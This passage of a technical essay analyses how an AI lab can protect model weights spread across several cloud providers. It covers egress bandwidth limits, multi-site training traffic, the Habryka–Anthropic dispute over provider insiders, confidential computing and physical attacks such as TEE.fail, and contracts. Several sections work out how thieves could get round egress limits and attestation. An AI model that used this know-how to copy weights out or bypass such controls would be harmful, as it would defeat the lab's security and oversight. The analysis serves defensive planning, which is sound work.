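| Leased connection | Nothing, unless the lab turns encryption on | Both providers and any carrier, if the lab adds no encryption |
| AWS to Google Cloud direct connection | The physical link between the two companies' devices | Both providers, if the lab adds no encryption |

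MACsec protects the lab from someone who taps the cable between the buildings. It doesn't hide the data from AWS or Google, because their devices decrypt it at each end. If the lab has encrypted the file for its destination, all three routes carry only ciphertext, so secrecy is a weak reason to prefer one over another.

A private route is still worth paying for because it makes the lab's other rules easier to enforce. The weight store on Google can refuse uploads from the internet, and the training network on AWS doesn't need a fast internet connection. AWS also measures how much of the link's capacity the customer is using, and the lab can set an alarm on that figure.

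The direct connections add their own risk because an administrator can create one with a few commands, without a technician's visit or a signed contract. Google Cloud says that customers can set one up in minutes, where they used to wait weeks for a circuit. The example lab should use a guardrail to let only a small network team create these connections, and it should treat an unexpected new one as an emergency.

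### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave an environment in a given time. It helps protect weights because they are large. A password or a design document is small enough to leak through almost any gap, but 2 TB of weights takes a while to transfer even on a good connection.

| Speed | Full checkpoint (12 TB) | Weights (2 TB) | Compressed to 4 bits (0.5 TB) | RAND's cautious threshold (0.2 TB) |
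|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 minutes | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 2.7 hours | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 160 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 hours | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 days | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 111 days | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 44 hours |

The limit slows a theft but doesn't prevent it, which gives the lab time to notice and respond. The right limit therefore depends on how fast the security team is. If the team needs 24 hours to spot and stop a suspicious transfer, a limit of 185 Mbit/s is just low enough to keep a thief from copying the full 2 TB. Keeping the thief from copying even 200 GB requires a limit ten times lower.

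The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to carry customers' answers. Suppose each of the example lab's 250 replicas on Google produces 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a piece of a word, about four characters long). Together they send about 2 megabytes of text a second, or 16 Mbit/s. With a limit of 20 Mbit/s, a thief who uses only the spare capacity needs 46 days to take 2 TB. Real services wrap each token in formatting that can be many times longer than the token, which would require a higher limit, so the lab should add the formatting on machines outside the restricted environment.

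The limit works only on traffic that passes through it. A copy made through the management interface into another customer's account would stay inside the provider's storage system and bypass the limit, so the lab has to block such copies with the guardrails on its storage.

#### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 report on the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 called the company's egress bandwidth controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures, which mostly followed established practice. According to the report, building the limits had already forced the company to work out how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed,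 but they were probably not that low in May 2025.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists egress controls first among ten security measures, but claims only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also lists technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, which would cover copies made through the management interface. The controls were still on the list in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether a caveat concerns egress. None of these accounts gives a figure for the egress limits.

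In 2025 Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. By May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The prototype it has built since then mainly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity. The isolated inference environments it now plans still have to receive new releases and send out answers, so they will probably need a narrow connection with measured traffic, which is the strictest form of egress limit.

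### Why several clouds make the limit harder to keep

At 10 Mbit/s, the lab's own release would take 18.5 days to reach Google, so every authorised route needs an exception to that limit. The example lab has routes from AWS to Google Cloud, Azure, CoreWeave and Oracle. At 10 Gbit/s, sending all five serving files for outside providers one after another takes 2.2 hours. If the lab releases a new version every week and opens the routes only while it uses them, they are open about 1.3% of the time. If it leaves them open for convenience, the real limit on AWS is 10 Gbit/s, regardless of the figure in the policy document.

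An exception can also allow more destinations than the lab intended. Customers of a cloud storage service generally share its public addresses, so a firewall rule that permits "Google storage" also permits other customers' buckets. The lab can avoid this by sending files over its private connection to an endpoint that allows access only to its own buckets. Exceptions tend to accumulate, and Anthropic's 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work.

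Separate limits on each cloud also let a thief with access to several clouds copy the weights faster than any one limit allows. All five of the example lab's providers hold a complete copy of the model on sale. With a cap of 10 Mbit/s on each, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 3.7 days instead of 18.5. Each provider's records would show only 400 GB leaving. Splitting one 10 Mbit/s allowance among the five wouldn't work, because the replicas on Google alone need 16 Mbit/s for customers' text.

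The lab also can't assume that every provider limits egress. Anthropic's report says that outside partners who host its models must have equivalent security controls. It names nine kinds, including audit logs and approval for access, but not egress limits. Anthropic's contracts may include them, but a lab that relies on egress limits should write them into its own contracts.

The example lab needs to keep one running total of all data that leaves any provider and compare it with the list of approved releases. Comparing totals is not enough, because the week's five files come to 10 TB, and a 2% tolerance for resent data and network overhead would hide 200 GB, RAND's cautious threshold. The lab should also check each transfer separately, by destination and number of pieces, and investigate any traffic to a destination with no approved release.

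### Training runs that span several sites

A release is one planned transfer. A training run that spans several sites sends large amounts of data between them for weeks.

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of machines average their updates after every step so that they continue with the same weights. For the example lab, one update at two bytes per parameter is 2 TB, the same size as the serving file. If a step takes 10 seconds, each of two sites has to send 1.6 terabits per second, enough to fill sixteen 100 Gbit/s connections.

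The largest companies can train one model across several of their own data centres. OpenAI said that it pre-trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centres at once. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that they could work on the same training job. Project Rainier, Amazon's cluster for Anthropic, also links several data centres. Anthropic still calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", which suggests that its largest runs are mostly there but doesn't rule out runs elsewhere. None of these companies has described training a frontier model on two providers' machines in a single run.

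Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then shares only the overall change in its weights. With an exchange every 500 steps, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024, Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. That model is only 1% of the size of the example lab's. The method may well work for larger models, but a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would want stronger evidence first.

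#### The traffic for one method

Suppose the example lab splits a run between AWS and Oracle and exchanges updates every 500 steps. At 10 seconds a step, each site sends 2 TB every 83 minutes. If both sites pause training during the exchange, a 100 Gbit/s connection delays them for 160 seconds, or about 3% of the time. If they keep training and spread the exchange over the whole interval, each site sends a steady 3.2 Gbit/s. The lab could also compress the updates to 4 bits per parameter.

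| Exchange | Traffic from each site | Time to copy 2 TB at that speed | Time to copy a 0.5 TB compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Every 500 steps | 3.2 Gbit/s | 83 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Every 500 steps, updates compressed to 4 bits | 0.8 Gbit/s | 5.6 hours | 83 minutes |

Each update has a value for every weight, so it is about as large as a copy of the model stored at the same precision. A bandwidth limit that allows one update per interval between exchanges therefore also allows one copy of the model to get out in that interval. To keep the 18.5 days of protection that a 10 Mbit/s limit gives, the lab could exchange uncompressed updates only once every 18.5 days, or about five times in a three-month run. DiLoCo's published results are for much shorter intervals.

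The lab can recover some protection by treating the two sites as one enclosure, with a fast connection between them and a low bandwidth limit on everything that leaves the pair. This is reasonable within a single provider, because the same company runs both sites under the same guardrails. Across two providers, the enclosure has two sets of staff and two kinds of network control, and nobody can tightly cap the connection between the sites.

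Extra traffic should also stand out, because the same amount of data should travel between the same machines every 83 minutes. But the connection needs some spare capacity. With 20% spare on top of 3.2 Gbit/s, a thief who used only the spare capacity could take 2 TB in about 7 hours, or a compressed copy in under two. The lab's security team would therefore have only hours to detect and stop the theft, compared with weeks under a 10 Mbit/s limit.

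The updates need the same encryption as the weights, because someone with a stolen checkpoint could use later updates to keep it current without stealing a complete model again.

#### Reinforcement learning on rented capacity

Splitting a run is easier in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the machines only run the model to generate attempts, as they would when serving users, and they don't need fast connections to each other. A lab could keep the training machines on one cloud and rent the rest wherever capacity is available. Prime Intellect split a run this way in 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model, using computers that volunteers contributed around the world.

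The machines that generate attempts need fresh weights as the model improves. If the example lab sent its model to another provider every 30 minutes, the transfers would average 8.9 Gbit/s, and each would contain a complete, working copy of an unreleased model. The release procedure can't run at that pace if two people must approve each transfer. They would have to approve the whole series in advance, with a fixed destination, interval and end date, and a program would have to refuse any transfer outside those terms.

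The example lab keeps each run on one provider, which is much easier to monitor than a run split across providers. An overflow job that copies a 2 TB starting file to Oracle and one 12 TB checkpoint back moves 14 TB in total. A run split between AWS and Oracle, with an exchange every 500 steps, would move about 35 TB a day in each direction.

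## Whether a lab can be safer than its least secure provider

The controls described so far, from storage rules to egress limits, run on machines that the provider owns. They restrict outsiders and the lab's own staff, but a provider insider (an employee or executive with access to those machines) may be able to bypass them.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, used this point to argue that Anthropic was probably breaking one of its safety promises. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, starts from the premise that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. If he is right, the example lab cannot become safer than its least secure provider, however much it spends on its AWS accounts.

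### Habryka's argument

The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version then in force required extra protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One part of ASL-3 covers misuse by customers, and the other covers theft of the weights.

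Habryka reasoned in four steps:

1. Claude's weights are on the providers' machines. Amazon and Google sell Claude in many regions, so both probably have copies in many ordinary data centres, without the precautions of high-security government clouds.
2. People at the provider can reach those machines. With a senior executive's backing, a provider's corporate espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to them in at least one data centre.
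3. A competent team with that access could take the weights from a serving machine without much difficulty.
4. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at its own providers.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise, though he didn't think its choice of providers was especially reckless. He objected to the policy, which he had long thought a poor guide to Anthropic's priorities, and wanted people to stop relying on such policies and push for other kinds of governance.

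The first step is sound for Amazon and Google but was weaker for Microsoft. Habryka published the post on the day Anthropic announced its Microsoft deal and assumed that copies of the weights were going to Microsoft's data centres. The version of Claude hosted on Azure arrived only in June 2026.

On the second step, it matters who gives the order. AWS says that nobody can log in to the hosts beneath its virtual machines, which should keep out a curious technician. That is much weaker evidence of protection against an order from AWS's leadership, because the company that wrote the host software can also change it. Habryka also doubted that Anthropic could see the providers' cameras or tamper-proof entry records. Even if it could, he argued, it couldn't confirm that the provider was truthful about where the machines were.

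For the third step he relied on general knowledge of security and on a paper by Anthropic about confidential inference, which describes what would make such theft harder. He took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that the data centres Anthropic uses did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. That is indirect evidence, since a company can publish recommendations for many reasons.

### Who counts as an insider

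The fourth step depends on a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling Anthropic out. The policy excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

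The footnote to the words "internal employees" also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those with "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or the ability to request temporary access. Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after the change took effect.

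Habryka thought that neither exclusion covered Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their teams wouldn't need a state's backing or unknown software flaws, and if companies like these counted as exceptional attackers, the list would be far longer than ten. "Insiders", he argued, meant people who work at Anthropic. The policy gives three different results depending on how one reads that word:

| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Does the promise cover theft ordered by a provider's executive? | Consequence |
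|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff with access | Yes | Anthropic must be able to stop the provider |
| Anyone with access to the machines, including the provider's staff | No | Anthropic keeps its promise, but the promise excludes the people who run the machines |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Yes, for anyone without that authorisation | Anthropic must be able to stop most of the provider's staff |

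The text favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and in the policy's changelog it justified the change by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. It also treats providers separately, as "third-party environments", and requires itself to document how its models will meet the standard there. The strongest textual evidence for the other side is that the definition mentions only access, not employment.

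The rule's purpose supports the opposite reading. According to the changelog, ASL-3 addresses the danger that many people could use an unguarded model to make weapons, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards) than through theft. A cloud company that stole Claude would most likely keep it for itself. By that logic, though, Anthropic had little reason to include corporate espionage teams, because any company's spies would probably do the same. The policy included them anyway, and readers could reasonably interpret that literally.

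### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, and that doing so would have violated the policy. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

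Anthropic can apply the same approvals, logs and egress limits on every cloud and still be unable to stop a provider from opening a server in its own data center. Habryka therefore asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern, and added some off-the-record comments.

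Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the scope argument more fully. He said the threat was outside the policy, separately from Clinton's point. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. He thought it natural to group a provider's trusted staff with a lab's own, because both have authorised access and both employers have reasons to limit how many people have it. With models at this level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, so he wanted security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers. He accepted that his reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for clearer wording.

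They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to machines, and a data centre manager may be able to walk up to a server, and perhaps log in to it, without permission to read the data on it.

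Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of authorised access and didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. That is the reading in the third row of the table, where most of a provider's staff are not sophisticated insiders and the promise covers them. He guessed that these staff would find it quite hard to take the weights, though he wasn't confident. Habryka saw that the concession revived his original argument. They still disagreed about whether the staff could take the weights, which the policy's wording can't settle.

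Habryka also pointed out that treating the heads of provider companies as authorised has an odd result. Anthropic apparently wouldn't count it as a security incident if Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind downloaded Claude's weights to study its architecture. A lab can avoid this confusion by stating in its contracts that nobody at the provider may read the weights, even people whose work requires access to the machines.

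### How likely is an attempt?

Habryka put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft has a corporate espionage team capable of stealing model weights at about 50%. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. The second estimate matters more, and it refers to an attempt, not a successful theft.

Both are guesses. The year is nearly over and no such theft has become public, but that is weak evidence. If one attempt in five became public within a year, a year with no public cases would reduce the 6% only to about 4.9%. The risk also accumulates over long contracts. At a constant 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt is 17% over three years and 46% over ten, the length of Anthropic's commitment to AWS. The annual risk could well rise over that time if models become more valuable.

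In a discussion of the post on Twitter, Habryka imagined a case in which the theft would look worthwhile. Suppose that 30% of a cloud company's value depends on having the best model, that stealing a rival's weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. By this crude estimate, the theft is worthwhile unless getting caught would cost more than 30% of the company's value.

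Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that executives wouldn't make such a calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send them to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers committed fraud over diesel emissions, apparently with less to gain. Hodak is probably right about most executives in most years. But a security policy is meant to cover unusual cases, and Anthropic had listed classes of attacker without saying it meant only those with ordinary motives.

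### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved most of the description of its protections into regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Its definition of the latter closely follows the old footnote, so it still isn't clear whether a provider's staff count as sophisticated insiders.

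The reason for the exclusion had changed, however. In 2025 Anthropic argued that theft by insiders didn't significantly affect the level of risk. In 2026 it said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the strongest states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The 2026 reason is about Anthropic's abilities, which makes it more useful for judging whether the weights are safe from a provider.

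Several of the ten security controls in Anthropic's February report protect staff accounts and devices. These include physical login keys, a list of approved programs for employees' computers, and hourly logins for powerful cloud identities. None of the ten would obviously stop somebody who reads a server's memory from beneath its operating system. Anthropic says it also analyses physical attacks and attacks on cloud infrastructure, and it has redacted some details, so it may have controls against provider insiders that it doesn't describe.

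The August 2026 Risk Report keeps the same scope, according to rud.is. In it, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet withstand attacks by the strongest states. It also names trends that make the weights harder to protect, including that new capacity keeps arriving from providers of "uneven security maturity". This statement is the closest Anthropic has publicly come to Habryka's rule.

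Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. The company plans to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer reach roughly level 4 on RAND's scale and guard against misuse by "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". "Other insiders" seems to cover more than employees, and the examples include contractors and the lab's chief executive, but not a provider's staff.

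According to one recommendation, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If such a regime covered Google and Anthropic, Anthropic wouldn't have to secure its weights against Google. No such regime exists yet, so by Anthropic's own reasoning, a lab should still treat a cloud provider that builds competing models as a threat to its weights.

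### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main technical way to keep weights from the company that runs the servers. Ordinary encryption protects weights on disk, but a server has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the server's lowest layer of software may then be able to read them. With confidential computing, the processor creates a protected area of memory that this software can't read, and encrypts what it writes to the server's main memory.

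The lab needs to know that a distant server is really working this way before it sends anything secret. For this it uses remote attestation, in which a chip proves which software it is running:

1. As the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and software it loads.
2. The lab's key service sends the server a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and the random number, using a private key that the chip's maker installed or certified.
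4. If the report is acceptable, the key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only the protected area can open it.

The example lab could apply this rule each time a serving machine starts:

```
release the key to the weights only if
    the chip makers' signatures are valid
    the software fingerprint is on the lab's approved list
    the firmware is recent enough and debugging is off
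    the report contains this request's random number
    the machine is on the lab's list of rented machines
```

If this works, the provider holds the hardware but can't read the weights, and a technician at a weak provider sees the same encrypted data as one at a strong provider. The lab must run the key service itself, or at least somewhere the provider can't control. Otherwise the provider would be checking its own machines, which protects the weights from individual employees but not from the company.

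#### What the chips and clouds offer

The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing. It relies on an Intel or AMD processor to protect the rest of the server, so the lab has to check reports from at least two manufacturers. Microsoft and later Google began selling confidential virtual machines with a single H100. One protected GPU is enough for a small model, but one replica of the example lab's model needs 32.

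For larger models, the lab also has to protect the connections between GPUs and between servers. The H100 doesn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs, and a replica spread over four servers also sends data across a network. Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, can encrypt the links within a server. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks would extend this protection across all 72 GPUs in a rack, which together have more than 20 TB of memory. A replica of the example lab's model would fit inside one protected rack, but the lab would have to move its service to this hardware, which began shipping only in August 2026.

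AWS has mostly relied on the design of its Nitro hosts, with attestation of the machine image, instead of Nvidia's protected mode. Oracle has offered confidential machines on AMD processors, but a lab that needs protected GPUs has to ask Oracle what it can add. The same is true of CoreWeave, where renting a whole bare-metal server keeps other customers off the machine but leaves the provider with physical access.

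Trainium and TPUs raise a different problem because the provider makes the chip. With Nvidia hardware, an outside company vouches for the GPU, but AWS would be vouching for its own Trainium chips in its own buildings, and Google would be doing the same for TPUs. Such proof still helps against a rogue employee, because a company can keep its signing keys from most of its staff. It can't show whether the company itself would cheat, which was Habryka's question. This is a serious limit for a lab that runs its largest jobs on these chips, as Anthropic does.

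#### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems, including the keys Intel machines use to sign their reports. They could then make an unprotected machine look protected, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU protections. A few weeks earlier, two similar projects, WireTap and Battering RAM, had defeated protections on servers with older memory.

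Software updates can't fully close these gaps, and Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their products defend against. The researchers recommended keeping the machines in physically secure places. That is reasonable for most customers, because a cloud's data centres keep strangers out, but it doesn't help in Habryka's scenario, where the attacker owns the data centre.

The results support his third step, but not completely. The researchers worked on machines they controlled, while a team inside a provider would also have to defeat the lab's own checks without anyone noticing a server that stops or moves. The last line of the key rule helps because a valid signature from an unknown machine is no longer enough. But the provider supplies the list of machines, so the rule works better against outsiders and low-level staff than against the provider as a whole.

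Confidential computing is still worth having because it stops remote administrators and support engineers from reading the weights. An insider would then need physical access, specialist skill and probably colleagues. Confidential computing would also bring the security of the example lab's weakest provider closer to that of its strongest against everyone except a determined company.

#### Splitting the model between providers

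The lab could instead split the model so that no provider ever has all of it. Google's machines might run the first half of the calculation for each token and Azure's the second half, so a thief at either provider would get only half of the weights.

If the halfway result for each token is 10,000 two-byte numbers, or 20 kilobytes, a replica that produces 2,000 tokens a second would send 320 megabits a second between the clouds, and 250 replicas would send 80 gigabits a second. That is 4,000 times the 20 Mbit/s egress limit in the earlier example, before counting customers' prompts. Each token would also wait for a round trip between the two companies, and an outage at either would stop the service. Half a model may still be valuable, given RAND's warning about stealing a quarter of one. No frontier lab is known to serve a model this way, and the example lab would probably do better to keep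 anything worth stealing away from its weakest provider.

### Contracts, courts and reputation

Where the hardware can't stop a provider from stealing the weights, the lab has to deter it. In the United States, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain is a federal crime. An individual can get up to ten years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let the secret's owner sue in federal court.

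The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so careless custody could weaken a lab's case as well as its defences. The example lab's contract with each provider should therefore state that the weights are confidential, name the few reasons for which staff may touch the machines, and forbid any attempt to copy or study the model. It should also require:

- Access records for the lab's machines, including physical entry.
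- A deadline for reporting a suspected breach, measured in hours.
- Inspections by an auditor whom the provider didn't choose.
- A right to leave at once, with its files erased, if a rival buys the provider.

Audits are better at finding ordinary failures than deliberate deception. A standard security audit samples records and checks that controls worked over a period, which can reveal staff who kept access after changing jobs. An auditor who depends on the provider's records is unlikely to discover that senior executives had them altered. Unannounced visits and checks of serial numbers against the lab's own list would help, though Habryka's objection about confirming what is in the building still applies.

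Reputation is probably the strongest protection at the largest clouds. Banks, hospitals and governments use AWS, Azure and Google Cloud on the understanding that the provider doesn't read its customers' memory. A provider caught reading a lab's memory could lose far more than the lab's business. CoreWeave has a similar incentive on a smaller scale. It says it serves most of the leading labs, and all of them would have reason to leave if it were caught. A cloud start-up with one large customer has less reputation to lose, although losing that customer might ruin it.

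All of these penalties depend on someone discovering the theft. They work well if the thief has to sell the model or run it in public, but much less well if a company can benefit from it in secret.

### Providers that build rival models

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent machines to Anthropic and build models of their own. A rival could secretly benefit from a stolen model more easily than any other thief, because it already has accelerators and engineers, as well as training runs that the model could improve.

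A thief could benefit from a stolen model without releasing it. Labs worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if the competitor collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model improves at risky tasks such as coding and cyber-offence. Anthropic shortens or rewrites much of Claude's visible reasoning to make the transcripts less useful, but someone with the weights can bypass this. If a transcript is 10,000 tokens long, one replica of the example lab's model, running on four servers, could produce 10,000 transcripts in about 14 hours. They would contain all the reasoning, and the lab would have no customer account to block.

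According to rud.is, Anthropic lists better defences against distillation among the reasons weight theft becomes more attractive. When a lab blocks distillation, the cheaper way to copy its model, rivals have more reason to try stealing the weights, and a rival that is also the lab's cloud provider has the most direct access to them.

However, these providers also have financial reasons not to steal weights. SpaceX would risk its contracts with Anthropic, and a theft could damage the stakes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own in Anthropic. OpenAI faces a milder version of the problem with Microsoft, which has little reason to steal OpenAI's models because it already has a licence to them. But the licence also means that OpenAI can't keep those weights from a company that sells competing models.

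These incentives make theft unlikely now, but they can change faster than a lab can move its machines. A provider that falls far behind in AI, or that expects to lose the lab's business anyway, has more to gain from theft and less to lose. If SpaceX gave Anthropic its 90 days' notice, SpaceX's reasons to protect the weights would start to weaken while the weights were still on its machines. The example lab should plan to remove its most valuable files from a rival's machines within days of such a notice and use the rest of the period to move customers.

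### When the rule fails

Habryka's rule holds for any single model, but it understates the risk. A lab that puts the same weights on several providers is usually a little more exposed than it would be on the least secure one alone, as in the invented case of one provider with a 10% risk and four with a 1% risk.

The rule fails when a lab keeps some models away from some providers, because a provider can't lose a model it never receives. If the example lab's successor stays on AWS, where the yearly chance of theft is 1%, a 10% chance of theft at CoreWeave doesn't add to the successor's risk. This depends on the one-way trust described earlier, without which an intruder at CoreWeave might be able to reach the successor on AWS. The version of the on-sale model that the lab is still training is at Oracle, so the lab has to decide whether that version is also too valuable for a weaker provider.

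Encrypted files are another exception. If a provider only stores a backup and the lab keeps the key elsewhere, the provider's staff can't read the weights, however poor the provider's security is. Once that provider also serves the model, the weights are in its machines' memory, and the exception no longer applies unless confidential computing protects them there.

Anthropic evidently has models it could place this way. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which provider's machines hold it. If it is only on the best-protected ones, Anthropic's most valuable weights could be much safer than Habryka's rule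 implies.

Restricting which customers can use a model doesn't restrict which providers hold its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but it has the same weights as the widely available Fable 5, which adds safeguards. Every provider that holds Fable 5's weights therefore also holds those of Mythos 5, and a thief who stole them would have the restricted model.

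A shortage of capacity may also force a lab to give up the exception. The largest block of accelerators available for a new training run could be at a provider with weaker security or a competing model, and a lab short of machines will be tempted to use it. Even if the successor is trained entirely on the best provider, it moves to the others on the day it goes on sale. If the example lab delayed the model's release on CoreWeave by six months, it would avoid the worst provider's risk for that time, while the model is most valuable, but lose whatever CoreWeave's share of the machines could have earned.

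## Four ways to organise a lab across providers

A lab has to choose how to divide its models, accounts and staff among its cloud providers. Delaying a model's release on one provider is a small example of that choice. Four designs cover most of the possibilities, and the example lab could adopt any of them with its five providers and 1,000 serving replicas.

Two emergencies show how the four arrangements differ. In one, a thief steals an administrator's login at CoreWeave. In the other, the lab has to cut off a provider within an hour, perhaps because intruders control that provider's management network. A provider is cut off once no program there can run the lab's models, unlock the lab's files or get credentials for its other clouds. Deleting the files and collecting proof takes much longer.

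### The designs

#### Home cloud

One provider, in this case AWS, holds the master copies and sends finished models to the others. The example lab already works this way.

- Accounts: six on AWS, for training, the master store, releases, keys, serving and logs. Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave have two each, one for the weight store and one for serving. Oracle has one for overflow training.
- Trust links: four, all leading out of AWS, in keeping with one-way trust.
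- Weight stores: the 24 copies at rest in the lab's inventory. The successor is only on AWS.
- Teams: a release team on AWS, a serving team for each of the other serving clouds, and a central security team that writes the rules.

#### Equal clouds

Every provider can train, store, release and serve every model.

- Accounts: all six kinds on all five providers, or 30 in total.
- Trust links: 20, or ten settings if the lab runs its own token issuer.
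- Weight stores: each provider has a master file, its serving files and a recent checkpoint of the successor.
- Teams: a complete team for each provider.

Keeping the providers equal takes a lot of copying. If AWS sends a 12 TB checkpoint to each of the other four every day, the four transfers take 10.7 hours in total at 10 gigabits per second. The fast routes out of AWS are then open about 44% of the time, compared with about 1.3% for weekly releases.

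#### Ranked clouds

The lab ranks its providers by how well they protect weights, and the rank limits which models each one receives.

- Accounts and trust links: the same as with a home cloud, and trust only runs from a higher rank to a lower one.
- Weight stores: the successor is only on AWS, the top rank. The model on sale is on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. CoreWeave and Oracle get only the previous release, which the lab still sells to customers who want a cheaper model.
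- Teams: the same as with a home cloud, plus a small group that decides the rank of each provider and each model.

#### Own layer

The lab rents whole servers and runs its own identity, storage and policy software on all of them instead of the providers' versions.

- Accounts: one per provider, which the lab uses only to rent, restart and return servers.
- Trust links: five. The machines at each provider prove their identity to the lab's issuer, and no provider's own tokens open anything.
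- Weight stores: the lab's storage software on rented disks, with the keys in devices that the lab controls. The models are in the same places as with a home cloud.
- Teams: one platform team runs the whole layer at every provider.

This design suits Nvidia servers better than cloud companies' own chips. AWS and Google normally rent out Trainium and TPUs as virtual machines inside their own clouds, so a lab that depends on those chips could build only part of the layer there.

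### A stolen administrator login at CoreWeave

An administrator of the lab's CoreWeave organisation can rewrite storage policies, log in to servers and read their disk caches. If the lab uses a home cloud, a thief with this access can reach the model on sale as a stored file, in disk caches and in 200 running copies, but nothing on CoreWeave gives access to the successor model on AWS.

The lab has to act on only one cloud:

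1. Disable the administrator's login in the lab's own identity system and end any open sessions.
2. Disable the key to the weight file on CoreWeave.
3. Revoke every storage key and access token that the administrator's account created, because the thief may have made a second way in.
4. Restore the access policies from a saved copy.
5. Check the logs for reads of the weights, and shut down any server that the thief logged in to.

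Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists two controls against stolen logins. Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved networks even if the credential is valid. A thief could copy the weights in less than an hour, so the network rule probably protects them better. It needs to cover the management interface as well as the files, or a thief could use the stolen login to change the rule.

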